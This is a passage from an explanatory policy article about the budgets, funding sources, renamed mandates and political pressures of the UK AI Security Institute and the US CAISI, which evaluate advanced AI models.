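IFP's limited version could run basic evaluations of the main risks but would have little capacity to work with industry or foreign partners. The fully equipped version would cost about as much as one F-35 fighter jet. The full version's budget includes roughly $6 million for computing, enough for about 34,000 attempts at Zero Energy at the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs. Building tests therefore costs much more than running them, at least when a company hosts the model. But AISI warned in July 2026 that cheap tests can understate a model's hacking ability and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI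 cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). CAISI would also need a larger budget to host the largest models itself.

The source of the money also matters. IFP supports a bill to create a foundation through which industry and philanthropists could help fund NIST's work, including CAISI's. This could provide talent and money that Congress won't, but some donors might be companies whose models CAISI tests, and they could threaten to stop donating. A compulsory levy on all large developers would avoid this problem.

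### New names and mandates

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the new name better reflected the serious risks its staff had always worked on, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not concentrate on freedom of speech or decide what counts as bias, according to the statement recorded by Parallel Parliament (2025). It also gained a criminal misuse team that works with the Home Office, according to UK Parliament's record of the announcement.

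AISI's work seems to have changed less than its name suggests. The institute still studies alignment (how reliably AI systems behave as intended) and how people can keep control of systems that don't. These are safety problems even when no criminal or foreign state is involved. The clearest limit on its work is discrimination, which the government left to other programmes. AISI therefore doesn't do the kind of bias testing that Whittlestone and Clark used as one of their main examples of what a state should measure.

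The American institute changed more. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI and gave it a stronger focus on national security and foreign AI. CAISI then published comparisons of Chinese and American models. But Transformer's sources say it still tests advanced models much as it did under President Biden.

Political interference in 2026 probably did more damage than the new mandate. In April the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, partly out of hostility to Anthropic, according to Transformer. In May the Commerce Department deleted a web page about the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The order to stop publishing model assessments came in June. OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list several vulnerabilities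 found by AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have reported some in confidence, but one would expect such a difference given its much smaller budget.

The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's existing role into law, which would make it harder for a future administration to sideline the centre and might help it recruit. It would also order a study of whether the centre should leave NIST and have more authority. Until Congress acted on the study, developers could still refuse to let CAISI test their models.
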